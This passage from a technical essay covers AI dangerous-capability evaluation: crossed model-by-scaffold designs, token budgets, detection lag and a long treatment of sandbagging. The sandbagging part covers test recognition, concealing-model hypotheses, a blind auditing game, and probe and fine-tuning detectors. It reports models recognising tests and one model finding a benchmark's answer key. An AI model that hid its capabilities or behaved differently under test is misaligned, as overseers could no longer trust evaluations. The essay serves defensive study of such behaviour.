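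An evaluator can still use a prior to divide the gain between ability and elicitation. Suppose the evaluator expects ability to rise by 0.8 and elicitation by 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2, and the score then rises by 1.5, which is 0.3 more than expected. If the two changes are independent and normally distributed, the evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to divide the extra 0.3 in proportion to their variances, 0.16 and 0.04. The resulting estimates are that ability rose by 1.04 and elicitation by 0.46, each with a standard deviation of 0.18. Further testing with the same set-up would not reduce this uncertainty.

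Elicitation can't exceed 0 (full elicitation), so a rise that continues long enough must eventually come from ability. An evaluator can use this fact only if they know how far below full elicitation the series began.

### Crossing models with methods

The evaluator can do much better by rerunning the old model with the new method. The table shows an example in log-odds, with success rates in brackets.

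| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −2.0 (12%) | −1.1 (25%) |
| New model | −1.4 (20%) | −0.5 (38%) |

An ordinary series contains only the top-left and bottom-right results, which show a total gain of 1.5. Rerunning the old model with the new method gives the top-right result, which lets us split that gain. Changing the method raised the old model's result from −2.0 to −1.1, a gain of 0.9, and changing the model then added 0.6. Without the rerun, the evaluator with the prior above would have attributed 1.04 of the gain to the model.

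The fourth result, for the new model with the old method, shows whether the two effects add. If they do, it should be −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4. Suppose it were −1.9 (13%) instead. The new method would then raise the new model's result by 1.4 but the old model's by only 0.9, which statisticians call an interaction. There would no longer be a single way to divide the gain of 1.5 between model and method, because the new model would be better by 0.1 with the old method and by 0.6 with the new one.

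This test needs a lot of data. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.5, so an interaction of 0.5 would be easy to miss. With 400 attempts per cell, the standard error falls to 0.25. The result also depends on the scale used to measure the effects. If effects multiply success rates, as in the product model, the expected success rate in the fourth cell is 18% instead of 20%, and 400 attempts per cell could not reliably distinguish these rates.

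### Why crossing doesn't give the level

Crossing identifies differences between models and between methods, but not how capable any model is. Write the expected score of model i with method j as aᵢ + bⱼ. For any constant c,

(aᵢ + c) + (bⱼ − c) = aᵢ + bⱼ

so every model could be more capable by c, and every method weaker by c, without changing a single result. The difference between two models tested with the same method is unaffected, because c cancels. A hundred models crossed with a hundred methods would leave c as free as four cells do.

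The results still raise the lower bounds. Since no method is better than 0, the old model's ability is at least −1.1, or 25%, whereas its original test showed only that it was at least 12%.

Determining c requires an anchor, such as a positive control. Suppose a control succeeds 75% of the time with the new method and would succeed 90% of the time under full elicitation. The new method then falls short of full elicitation by 1.1 in log-odds. If the shortfall is the same for the other models, the old model's capability θ is 50% and the new one's is 65%.

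A prior can be mistaken for an anchor. If an evaluator gives every ability and every method an independent normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, then after unlimited results from n models and m methods, the standard deviation of c is 1/√(n + m). Ten of each would reduce it to 0.22, but all of this apparent precision about the level comes from assuming that the average ability and average method strength are known in advance.

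Evaluators don't have to run every combination of model and method, as long as shared models or methods link the results. *Agent psychometrics* uses such links to combine leaderboards with few agents in common. Its additive statistical model also predicted results for pairings of model and scaffold that were absent from the data used to fit it. On a set of software tasks, it ranked a success above a failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only task difficulty. This supports additivity as an approximation, though an interaction in one pairing would barely affect the ranking score. *Agent psychometrics* cautions that model and scaffold effects may stop being additive as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

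The overlap that links evaluations can be small. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), scaffold and benchmark effects avoid complete confounding only because one scaffold spans eight benchmarks and a second connects another. Estimates for scaffolds that appear on only one benchmark rely more on the assumption that all scaffold effects come from a common distribution. Errors also accumulate along a chain of comparisons. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of 0.3, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.9.

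### Counting independent comparisons

A 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Benchmark Method-Comparisons Are Posterior Identifiability Problems*, applies the same reasoning to comparisons of methods by benchmark score. It treats the gap between two scores as the sum of three unknown quantities, which are the effect of the algorithm, an interaction with the kind of workload, and an interaction with the hardware. Each benchmark run supplies one linear equation in these unknowns, plus normally distributed noise. The algorithm's effect can be identified only if the experiment includes enough linearly independent equations. The number of linearly independent equations is called the rank of the design.

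In one experiment, the posterior standard deviation of the algorithm's effect was 0.75 with one workload, essentially the same as in the prior, and 0.012 with five. The drop came at three workloads, equal to the number of unknowns. Another experiment kept the rank fixed but made the equations increasingly similar. The reduction in uncertainty shrank from 95% to 27%, so a design with enough equations can still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

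The paper proposes that every comparison report its list of hidden parts, the rank of its design, how far the posterior has narrowed from the prior, and a credible interval for the headline gap. In the example above, two ordinary scores give two equations for four unknowns, and the rerun of the old model adds a third. The fourth cell only reduces sampling error in the estimates of the additive effects, so it can be used to test whether the effects add.

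### Do the effects add?

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) observes that researchers rarely address directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Several teams published experiments in 2026 that crossed models with scaffolds, and most found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. On the easiest questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 percentage points for one Anthropic model to 3 for another. At the next level of difficulty, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the largest was for Opus, the strongest Anthropic model tested. The paper calls a comparison of two models under two different scaffolds "close to uninterpretable".

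*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with each of four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold shifted a single model's score by as much as 27 points, and one scaffold was the worst for all three models. Another scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. However, each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks and one attempt per task, so the 27-point change amounted to four tasks.

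The scale matters in real data as well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the effects of model and scaffold are additive in percentage points. In log-odds, the losses were 1.4 and 1.8. The ratios differ even more, since Claude's score fell by half and GPT-5's by about three quarters. A comparison that gave GPT-5 the better scaffold and Claude the worse one would have reversed their order.

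*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with each of seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models' scores varied less across harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73 between strength and variation), but not on the share of tasks that earned full credit (+0.16). *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs, and counts the interaction as part of the harness's share. This is a convention, and counting the interaction as part of the model's share would be equally correct arithmetically.

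Interactions are to be expected when scaffolds change how a model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested three models, each with three of four scaffolds, on reproducing the results of scientific papers. Runs that found and repaired the cause of an error succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for runs that abandoned the original code and started again. Scaffolds steered the models towards different strategies, and the paper concludes that the two effects are "not cleanly separable".

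Even so, crossing models with elicitation methods is worth the effort, because an ordinary series of evaluations can't separate model progress from better elicitation. If the split between the two changes with the order of comparison, it is still informative as long as the evaluator reports both versions.

### What reruns of older models show

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a large rerun of this kind. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR added tasks, moved to new testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 older models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the new set-up did not create the trend. But the tasks and software changed together, so the rerun can't separate their effects. METR had estimates for 33 models, but could not rerun some of the others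 because they were no longer public or needed substantial changes to the scaffold.

Such changes reintroduce the confounding. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR tested most models with the same scaffold but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. According to a METR employee who commented on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR also retested the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on updated tasks and ran the new OpenAI models on the original ones, so that each chart used a single version of the tasks.

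AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* has the clearest evidence on token budgets. AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and added a tool that condensed each model's history. All the models improved, but the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Although the models used the same type of scaffold, AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

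*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends this to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, tested on software, mathematics and medical tasks. It warns that evaluations with small inference budgets may miss progress in a model's ability to use large ones.

The token budget affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of the best current models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller.

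These figures imply that the larger budget helps newer models far more than older ones. At one doubling every 79 days, the middle of the slower range, horizons double 4.6 times in a year. A trend 60% steeper adds 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven, which is the whole gain that the best current models get from the larger budget. If the fitted trends are right, models from a year earlier must therefore have gained little from it. Each rate of progress holds only for a particular budget, so neither is the true rate.

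Better scaffolds can instead help weaker models more. *HarnessX* (2026) tested an automated system that improves harnesses on a set of household tasks. The weakest model's success rate rose by 44 percentage points, from 53%, while two stronger models gained 11 and 21 points. The 100% ceiling probably explains part of the difference, since a model that starts at 80% can't gain 44 points.

Evaluators can hold elicitation constant to make scores comparable. AISI did this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledged that this understates what models can do, but without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. If the effects of model and elicitation are additive, a constant method gives correct differences between models. AISI later found that they interact, which means the method measures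 progress at 2.5 million tokens and misses much of the progress that better-funded users would see. Evaluators could estimate how much it misses by adding a small crossed set of runs at a large budget alongside the constant series.

### How far tests fall behind a rising danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how imperfect tests track a danger that keeps growing. It places all dangers, and the tests for them, on one scale of severity, y. The true danger level at time t is yₜ, and tests for levels above yₜ never detect anything. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects.

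The strength of the tests at each level is their sensitivity, r(y), the rate at which they detect danger of level y, ignoring tests for higher levels. For ŷ to equal x, the tests at x must detect something and all the tests above x must miss. If F(x) is the probability that ŷ is no higher than x, its density is therefore r(x) × F(x). The slope of ln F is then r(x), and adding up the slopes between x and yₜ, where F is 1, gives

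F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to yₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this is exp(−k(yₜ − x)). The estimate then falls short of the truth by an average of

(1 − exp(−k × yₜ)) / k

which approaches 1/k as the danger rises. It starts lower only because ŷ can't fall below zero.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5 and danger rising by 1 at each step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their figures. The lag is the average number of steps from crossing the threshold to detection, counting only the crossings that the tests detect.

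| Where the tests are sensitive | Strong tests: lag | Strong tests: missed crossings | Weaker tests: lag | Weaker tests: missed crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0.5 | Under 0.01% | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | About 40% |

In the second row, sensitivity drops soon after the threshold, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The weaker tests then miss 40% of crossings, but their average lag improves because it excludes the crossings they never detect. Reporting only the lag would make the worse tests look better. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, both sets of tests miss more than 80% of crossings.

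When Bova and colleagues swapped the sensitivities to concentrate on severe dangers, making tests weak below level 6 and strong above it, the estimate was far too low by the time danger reached the threshold, and the lag grew by about one step. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also expect competition to make developers cut investment in new tests. Accurate early estimates could then give false reassurance just before the tests stop keeping up.

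The paper defines bias as the expected estimate minus the true level but describes it as positive. Under that definition the bias is negative, because the model excludes false positives and so the estimate never exceeds the true level. The paper is actually discussing the shortfall, which is the true level minus the estimate. Bova and colleagues excluded false positives to keep the mathematics tractable.

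They also treat the sensitivity as known. They considered applying the model to tests by METR and Apollo Research but decided that real sensitivities are hard to infer. Real evaluations combine several suites, can produce false positives, and may miss more or fewer dangers as AI models improve.

### When nobody knows the sensitivity

Uncertainty about k widens the error bars and also raises the chance that every test misses. If k is known to be 1, the chance that tests covering a distance L above the threshold all miss is exp(−L). If the evaluator's prior for k is instead an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, that chance is 1/(1 + L). With the threshold at 5 and danger at 10, the chance rises from 0.7% to 17%, and low values of k cause most of the misses.

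With the uncertain k, the expected shortfall also keeps growing as the danger level rises, instead of levelling off. It is ln(1 + yₜ), which is 1.8 at level 5 and 2.4 at level 10. When k is 1, the shortfall is about 1 at both levels.

An evaluator needs to estimate how dangerous a model may be from the highest danger level detected. Suppose the highest level detected is 3, and that every true level from 0 to 10 was equally likely before testing. The probability that the true level is already above 5 is 13% if k is known to be 1 and 24% if k is uncertain.

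A trend in ŷ, like a trend in scores, can reflect changes in the models or in elicitation. If k doubles from 0.5 to 1, the average shortfall falls from about 2 to 1, and ŷ rises by about one level although the models are no more dangerous. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem for an unchanged set of tests by assuming that results persist, so a test that missed an existing danger keeps missing it. Running old models through improved tests would reveal a rise caused by the tests, and positive controls at several levels of severity could help estimate k.

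### Models that are already released

After a model is released, its ability (a in the state-space model) stays constant as long as its weights don't change, but elicitation (b) keeps improving as people find better ways to use the model. Suppose evaluators measure a success rate of 1.8% (−4 in log-odds) just before release and consider 10% (−2.2) dangerous. If elicitation improves by 0.9 in log-odds a year, users will reach 10% in two years.

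The gain of 0.9 comes from rerunning the old model in the crossed example. Rerunning old models therefore helps evaluators forecast the future scores of models now on the market, as well as explain past scores. The forecast is uncertain, so developers need a safety margin. If yearly gains are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a developer who wants to be 95% confident that a model's success rate will stay below 10% for two years needs a rate of at most about 0.7% at release. Showing that at the 95% confidence level takes more than 400 attempts without a success.

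Some improvements in elicitation require little human work. *MemoHarness* (2026) used an automated search to improve the harness around an unchanged model, which raised its score on command-line tasks from 72% to 81% and on financial analysis from 60% to 77%. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 49% without one. All 11 builder configurations improved its score, and with the best scaffold it outscored the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. These benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, but the experiment shows a way for progress in new models to improve the elicitation of old ones. An evaluator who assumes that ability and elicitation change independently may therefore underestimate how fast the risk from released models grows when new models improve quickly. AISI adds that falling prices per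 token will let more people afford large token budgets.

A developer's options for responding to this depend on how it released the model. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can retest it, add safeguards or withdraw it. AISI points out that monitoring, automated filters and bans on users depend on controlling access, so developers can't apply them universally once the weights are public. An evaluation before an open-weight release therefore has to allow for elicitation methods that don't yet exist.

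## When a model performs worse because it is being tested

Most of the calculations so far treated the detection rate e as independent of the capability θ. But a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. If it underperforms when it recognises one, e falls as θ rises, and the strongest models could get some of the lowest scores.

Taylor and colleagues describe several ways a model with a dangerous capability could still score low on an evaluation. The model might hide the capability strategically, or a malicious developer might train it to fail evaluations. A well-meaning developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow method that only hides it.

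### When a stronger model scores lower

Suppose, as an extreme example, that e = 1 − θ. The success rate is then θ × (1 − θ), so a model with a θ of 0.2 and a model with a θ of 0.8 both succeed on 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of attempts.

With a uniform prior on θ, 16 successes in 100 attempts give a posterior with two equal peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is 50%, and further attempts will not change it. The posterior mean is also 0.5, which is far from both peaks. The density at 0.5 is only 9% of its height at the peaks, and after 400 attempts in total with the same success rate it is less than 0.01%.

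Only the prior can make one peak more probable than the other. If the prior favours weak models, with a density of 2 − 2θ, then θ = 0.2 is four times as probable as θ = 0.8 both before and after the test.

Comparing the scores of successive models would also be misleading. As θ rose from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate would fall from 25% to 16% to 5%, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the models were getting weaker. A success rate above 25% would refute this formula, but a looser link between e and θ would be harder to rule out.

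The success rate is still a lower bound on θ if recognising a test can only lower a model's score, but recognition can also raise the score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that found a benchmark's answer key by using the reasoning ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

### A concealing model as a third hypothesis

In the running example, the evaluator gives the capability a 10% chance of being present. Suppose this consists of an 8% chance that the model is capable and open, with a uniform prior for e, and a 2% chance that it is capable but concealing, in which case it never succeeds in a test. The evaluator then makes twenty attempts, and all of them fail.

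| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 20 failures | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable | 90% | 1 | 97.4% |
| Capable and open | 8% | 1/21 | 0.4% |
| Capable and concealing | 2% | 1 | 2.2% |

The probability that the model is capable falls to about 2.6%, and the case in which it conceals its capability accounts for 84% of that probability. If concealment were impossible, the probability would have fallen to 0.53%.

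The arithmetic is the same as for a method with a 20% blind-spot probability. But a different method may avoid a blind spot, whereas a model that conceals its ability may underperform under every method it recognises as a test. If the evaluator had spread the 20 attempts over four independent methods, the probability would be 2.2%, compared with 0.009% if concealment were impossible.

Positive controls don't solve this problem, because a cooperative control shows only how well a method works on cooperative models. Earlier, eight successes in ten control runs lowered the posterior to 0.00003%. Here the same control would practically rule out the open case but do nothing to rule out the concealing case, so the posterior would be 2.2%.

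Averaging the detection rates doesn't help either. Suppose a fifth of capable models conceal their ability, and e is 0 for them and 0.8 for the rest. The average is 0.64, and putting that into the formula for repeated attempts gives a capable model about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing all 20 attempts. The actual chance is at least 20%, because the concealing models would fail every time.

The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is only an illustration. If we assigned 0.2% to concealment and 9.8% to the open case, the probability after 20 failures would be 0.7%. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably expose sandbagging by current models, which is a reason to choose a low figure for those models.

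### Can models recognise tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of answers indicating that it was a test.

The reported measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. One would expect this if e could fall as θ rises, although there were only two or three models from each company.

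Measuring this ability is also an elicitation problem. A fixed set of questions understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. They also found that all the models tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use, which can distort comparisons when the transcripts come from a mixture of models. Finally, they had to assume that models answer honestly. Nobody has tested this assumption, and a model that hides a dangerous capability might also hide that it recognises tests.

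A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. Some evidence of unprompted recognition comes from models that mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research saw this in up to a third of its scheming tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* cites about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend, and they exclude cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

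There is also evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour on safety-relevant tasks. This makes it plausible that a model's performance could depend on whether it recognises a test, but it doesn't show that any current model hides a dangerous capability.

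### The case that behavioural tests cannot settle the question

Two arguments from 2026 conclude that no amount of behavioural testing can distinguish certain models. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes the case for alignment, but the reasoning carries over to capability if failing a dangerous task takes the place of behaving well. It has four premises:

1. A test is finite, so evaluators see how a model behaves in only a limited set of interactions.
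2. The model's behaviour can depend on some signal that is correlated with being in a test, even if the signal is unreliable.
3. The possible models include some that behave identically in the test and differently elsewhere.
4. Evaluators see only behaviour.

The results can therefore narrow the possibilities to a set of models that would all have behaved this way in the test, but cannot identify which of them was tested. This is non-identifiability again, with a new cause. A finite test provides little evidence about tasks it leaves out, even when the model has no signal that it is being tested. If there is such a signal, the model may also respond differently to the same request after release, so covering more tasks isn't enough.

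The third premise is that such models are possible, not that they are likely. In the three-hypothesis case, the concealing and incapable models are equally likely to fail, so failures leave the odds of concealing to incapable at 2 to 90. An evaluator who started at 2 to 9 million could accept the whole argument and remain unworried, because failures would leave those odds unchanged too.

Santos-Grueiro supports the premise with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to behave well when a prompt makes clear that it is a test. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied a test. This shows that such models can exist, and suggests that evaluators may catch crude versions by varying how obvious the test is. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests are still useful for finding failures within the conditions they cover.

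Mahran assumes that a model's reply depends on an input only through the distinctions the model draws between inputs, and that a strong model draws every distinction that some weaker model draws. The strong model therefore has the information it needs to give the weaker model's reply to every input. If it does so exactly, an evaluator who reads only the replies can't tell the two models apart, even with an adaptive test.

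The theorem proves that a rule for imitating the weaker model exists, but not that the strong model could find or compute it. It also applies only to exact imitation by models that carry no memory from one prompt to the next. If the imitation is imperfect, an evaluator can tell the two models apart by testing an input where their replies visibly differ. But this would show only that the tested model isn't that particular weaker model, because some honest model could have produced the same replies. To infer that the model is concealing its abilities, the evaluator has to assume something about the mistakes that honest weak models make.

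Mahran concludes that a safety case built on behavioural tests alone must assume that the model cooperates. That seems right if the safety case claims to be a proof. An evaluator who only needs to show that concealment is unlikely has more options. A real model may conceal its abilities imperfectly, fine-tuning may undo the concealment, and evaluators can examine more than the model's replies. Mahran's theorem doesn't rule out learning from what fine-tuning reveals, because it treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent.

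### Concealment has to be consistent

A model that underperforms only when it detects a test will miss some tests and mistake some real use for tests. Suppose the scores it uses to tell the two apart follow normal distributions with the same spread, and its AUROC is 0.89. To underperform in 99% of tests, it would also have to underperform in 72% of real use. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an AUROC of 0.95 for agentic tasks. At that level, the model would still have to underperform in 50% of real use.

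A model that hid its abilities so often would be of limited use to most attackers. This is less reassuring for a model that might cause harm on its own, since it may need only a few opportunities. The same calculation is also a reason for evaluators to vary their tests. If the model balances the two kinds of error, it will fail to recognise about 19% of tests, so 20 varied tests would very probably include one that it mistakes for real use, while 20 nearly identical tests might include none.

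Patterns of right and wrong answers can also reveal concealment. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 192 language models to estimate how hard each question is. It then calculates a "person-fit" statistic, which is low when a model gets easy questions wrong and hard ones right. Schools use such statistics to look for cheating and careless answers.

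The detector was tested on models instructed to behave with exaggerated caution in a test of harmful requests. It had no labels showing which runs were affected, and its threshold was set to flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs when the caution applied to one category of question and 97% when a phrase triggered the caution, but only 35% when the caution applied to every question. Uniform caution is harder to detect because it produces results much like those of an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Adding a comparison with the model's past ability raised detection to between 94% and 97% for every type of caution.

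If the person-fit rates applied to the running case, a clean result would lower the probability of the capability from 2.6% to 0.7% for selective concealment, but only to 2.0% for uniform concealment. The rates may well not apply, because the experiment involved caution rather than hidden ability, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models that vary their answers more cleverly could be harder to catch. The comparison with past ability also requires an estimate from before the model began to underperform.

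Clinical psychologists have long used multiple-choice questions to detect patients who exaggerate memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance, so a score far below chance suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get ten or fewer right about once in 7,300 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small language models instructed to underperform instead favour answers in certain positions. A model that always chose the same letter would score at about chance if the correct answers were evenly spread. A score near chance is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't concealing what it knows, although a score far below chance is still good evidence that it is.

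### What a blind audit found

The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues at AISI is the most realistic test of whether people can find concealing models. The auditors received five models and didn't know that two of them underperformed on some tasks. They also had a weaker model they knew was honest. They spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and probes of the models' internal activations, then another 80 after getting permission to fine-tune. To win, they had to assign each concealing model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%.

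| Model | Actual behaviour | Auditors' probability before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before fine-tuning, the auditors suspected all three honest models but only one of the two concealing ones. They missed Cedar, which they said was the only one of the five that anyone should deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, while the honest models looked suspicious because of odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate, and the auditors' probabilities may be exaggerated because the rules rewarded confidence.

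Yew was a copy of the weak model that the auditors already trusted, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors expected a large model to do better, so they mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Mahran argues that any test of a concealment detector should therefore include models that really are weak, because otherwise a detector that only flags weakness will look effective.

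The auditors had done better in an easier trial game, where they used transcripts to catch one of two concealing models and made no false accusations. The concealing models in that game made more obvious mistakes, and the honest ones had no distracting habits.

The fine-tuning on a single demonstration described earlier revealed Cedar's underperformance. It would probably have revealed Oak's too, but the auditors ran out of time before they could try it on the hacking tasks. Training Cedar on one task also raised its scores on others, but this kind of training didn't reveal selective underperformance like Oak's. An evaluator who can't safely train a model on a dangerous task would therefore have trouble detecting a model that underperforms only on that task.

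Honest models sometimes improve after fine-tuning too, so a higher score doesn't prove concealment, but it raises the lower bound on θ. If fine-tuning doesn't reveal the capability, the model is less likely to have it. If fine-tuning had a 90% chance of revealing the capability in either kind of capable model, the probability in the running case falls from 2.6% to about 0.26%. If the chance was only 50%, the probability falls to 1.3%. Results from password-locked models would support a high chance, if they carry over to real concealment.

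Fine-tuning also needs someone who can supply or recognise good answers, which may be difficult once models surpass their supervisors. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) tested fine-tuning with weak supervision on mathematics, science and competitive coding. Training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning could reliably restore the performance of a model that was hiding its ability. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and that the hiding may have been superficial. The method also requires that the model be unable to tell training from deployment, so a model that is good at recognising tests might defeat it.

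### Evidence from inside the model

The arguments that behavioural tests can't separate some models apply only to evidence that the model controls. If a model that hides a capability and a model that lacks it give the same replies but have different internal activations, a probe that reads those activations can have a likelihood ratio other than 1.

The auditing game shows both the promise and the difficulty of this. Probes trained to detect dishonesty gave high readings for Cedar across many tasks when the auditors had found nothing through transcripts or prompting, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and gave Oak no higher readings when it was underperforming than when it wasn't. Maple's readings looked suspicious too, but only because the auditors had compared them with too narrow a sample of ordinary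 conversations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* cites later work in which probes varied between models and transferred poorly between kinds of deception.

Adding noise to a model's weights is another way to look for concealment, since it may disrupt the hiding more than the ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* called the resulting rise in scores a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game and were less convinced. They thought it could have worked with a lot of effort, but it gave false positives, perhaps because it also improved models that were under-elicited but not sandbagging.

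*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* has a more encouraging result for dangerous tasks. Its method uses as few as two to five pairs of examples to find a direction in a model's activations that separates honest answers from sandbagged ones. A direction learned from school science questions also restored hidden answers about hazardous topics, so evaluators may not need dangerous examples. However, the direction differed for each of the three ways the researchers induced sandbagging, and an evaluator wouldn't know which one to look for in an unfamiliar model.

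Mahran's analysis suggests combining sources. If a model controls only its written reasoning, and the evaluator checks that reasoning against system logs and probe readings, the model can hide only what all the other sources miss. Adding a second probe doesn't help if it misses the same things as the first. A clean reading has little value until someone has measured how often the probe detects concealing models and how often it flags honest ones. For example, if a probe that detects 70% of concealing models and flags 10% of others found nothing, the probability in the running case would fall from 2.6% to 1.2%. Taylor and colleagues say that, even counting the trial game, their ten models and single team of auditors are too few to estimate such rates.

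## Reporting the result and making a decision

The decision to release a model after testing should depend on both the probability that it has a dangerous capability and the kind of harm that capability could cause. A 1% chance may be acceptable for one kind of harm and far too high for another.

### The decision rule

Suppose a developer can either proceed with a release or delay it to build safeguards. It can make two mistakes. If it proceeds and the model has the capability, it has missed a danger. If it delays and the model lacks the capability, the delay was needless. With a posterior probability P that the capability is present, the expected costs are

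proceeding: P × cost of a missed capability

delaying: (1 − P) × cost of a needless delay

The developer should proceed if the first cost is no larger than the second. Rearranging gives

posterior odds ≤ cost of a needless delay / cost of a missed capability

If missing a capability is 100 times as bad as delaying needlessly, the developer should proceed only when the odds that the model has the capability are 1 to 100 or lower (a probability of at most 0.99%). The table applies this threshold to the running case, with a 10% prior and 20 failed attempts.

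| Assumption about e | Posterior | Odds | Decision at a cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.2 | 0.13% | 1 to 781 | Proceed |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.53% | 1 to 189 | Proceed |
| 30% blind spot, otherwise uniform | 3.6% | 1 to 27 | Delay |

The test results are the same in every row, so whether the developer releases the model depends on the assumption about elicitation. The assumption would stop mattering only if the cost ratio were below 27, where the developer should proceed in all three cases, or above 781, where it should delay in all three.

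It helps to work out which values of the blind-spot probability, w, would change the decision. If e is uniform apart from a blind spot, the developer can proceed after 20 failures only if w is at most 4.5%. Further failures could raise that limit, but to no more than 9%. Values from 1% to 15% all seemed defensible earlier for a cyber evaluation, so the decision can depend on an estimate of w that could be several times too high or too low.

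The decision also depends on the prior for the capability. At a prior of 1%, the developer should proceed under all three assumptions. At 20%, it should delay under the uniform assumption as well, because the odds that the model has the capability would be 1 to 84.

### Acting when the data leave a range

More failures with the same method won't show which row of the table is right. An evaluator can still act in at least three ways.

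The first option is to put a single prior on the three assumptions and average over them. If the evaluator finds them equally plausible, their likelihood ratios of 0.012, 0.048 and 0.333 average 0.131. The posterior is then 1.4%, and the developer should delay. If the evaluator gave the blind-spot assumption a weight below about 20% and split the rest equally between the other two, the developer could proceed.

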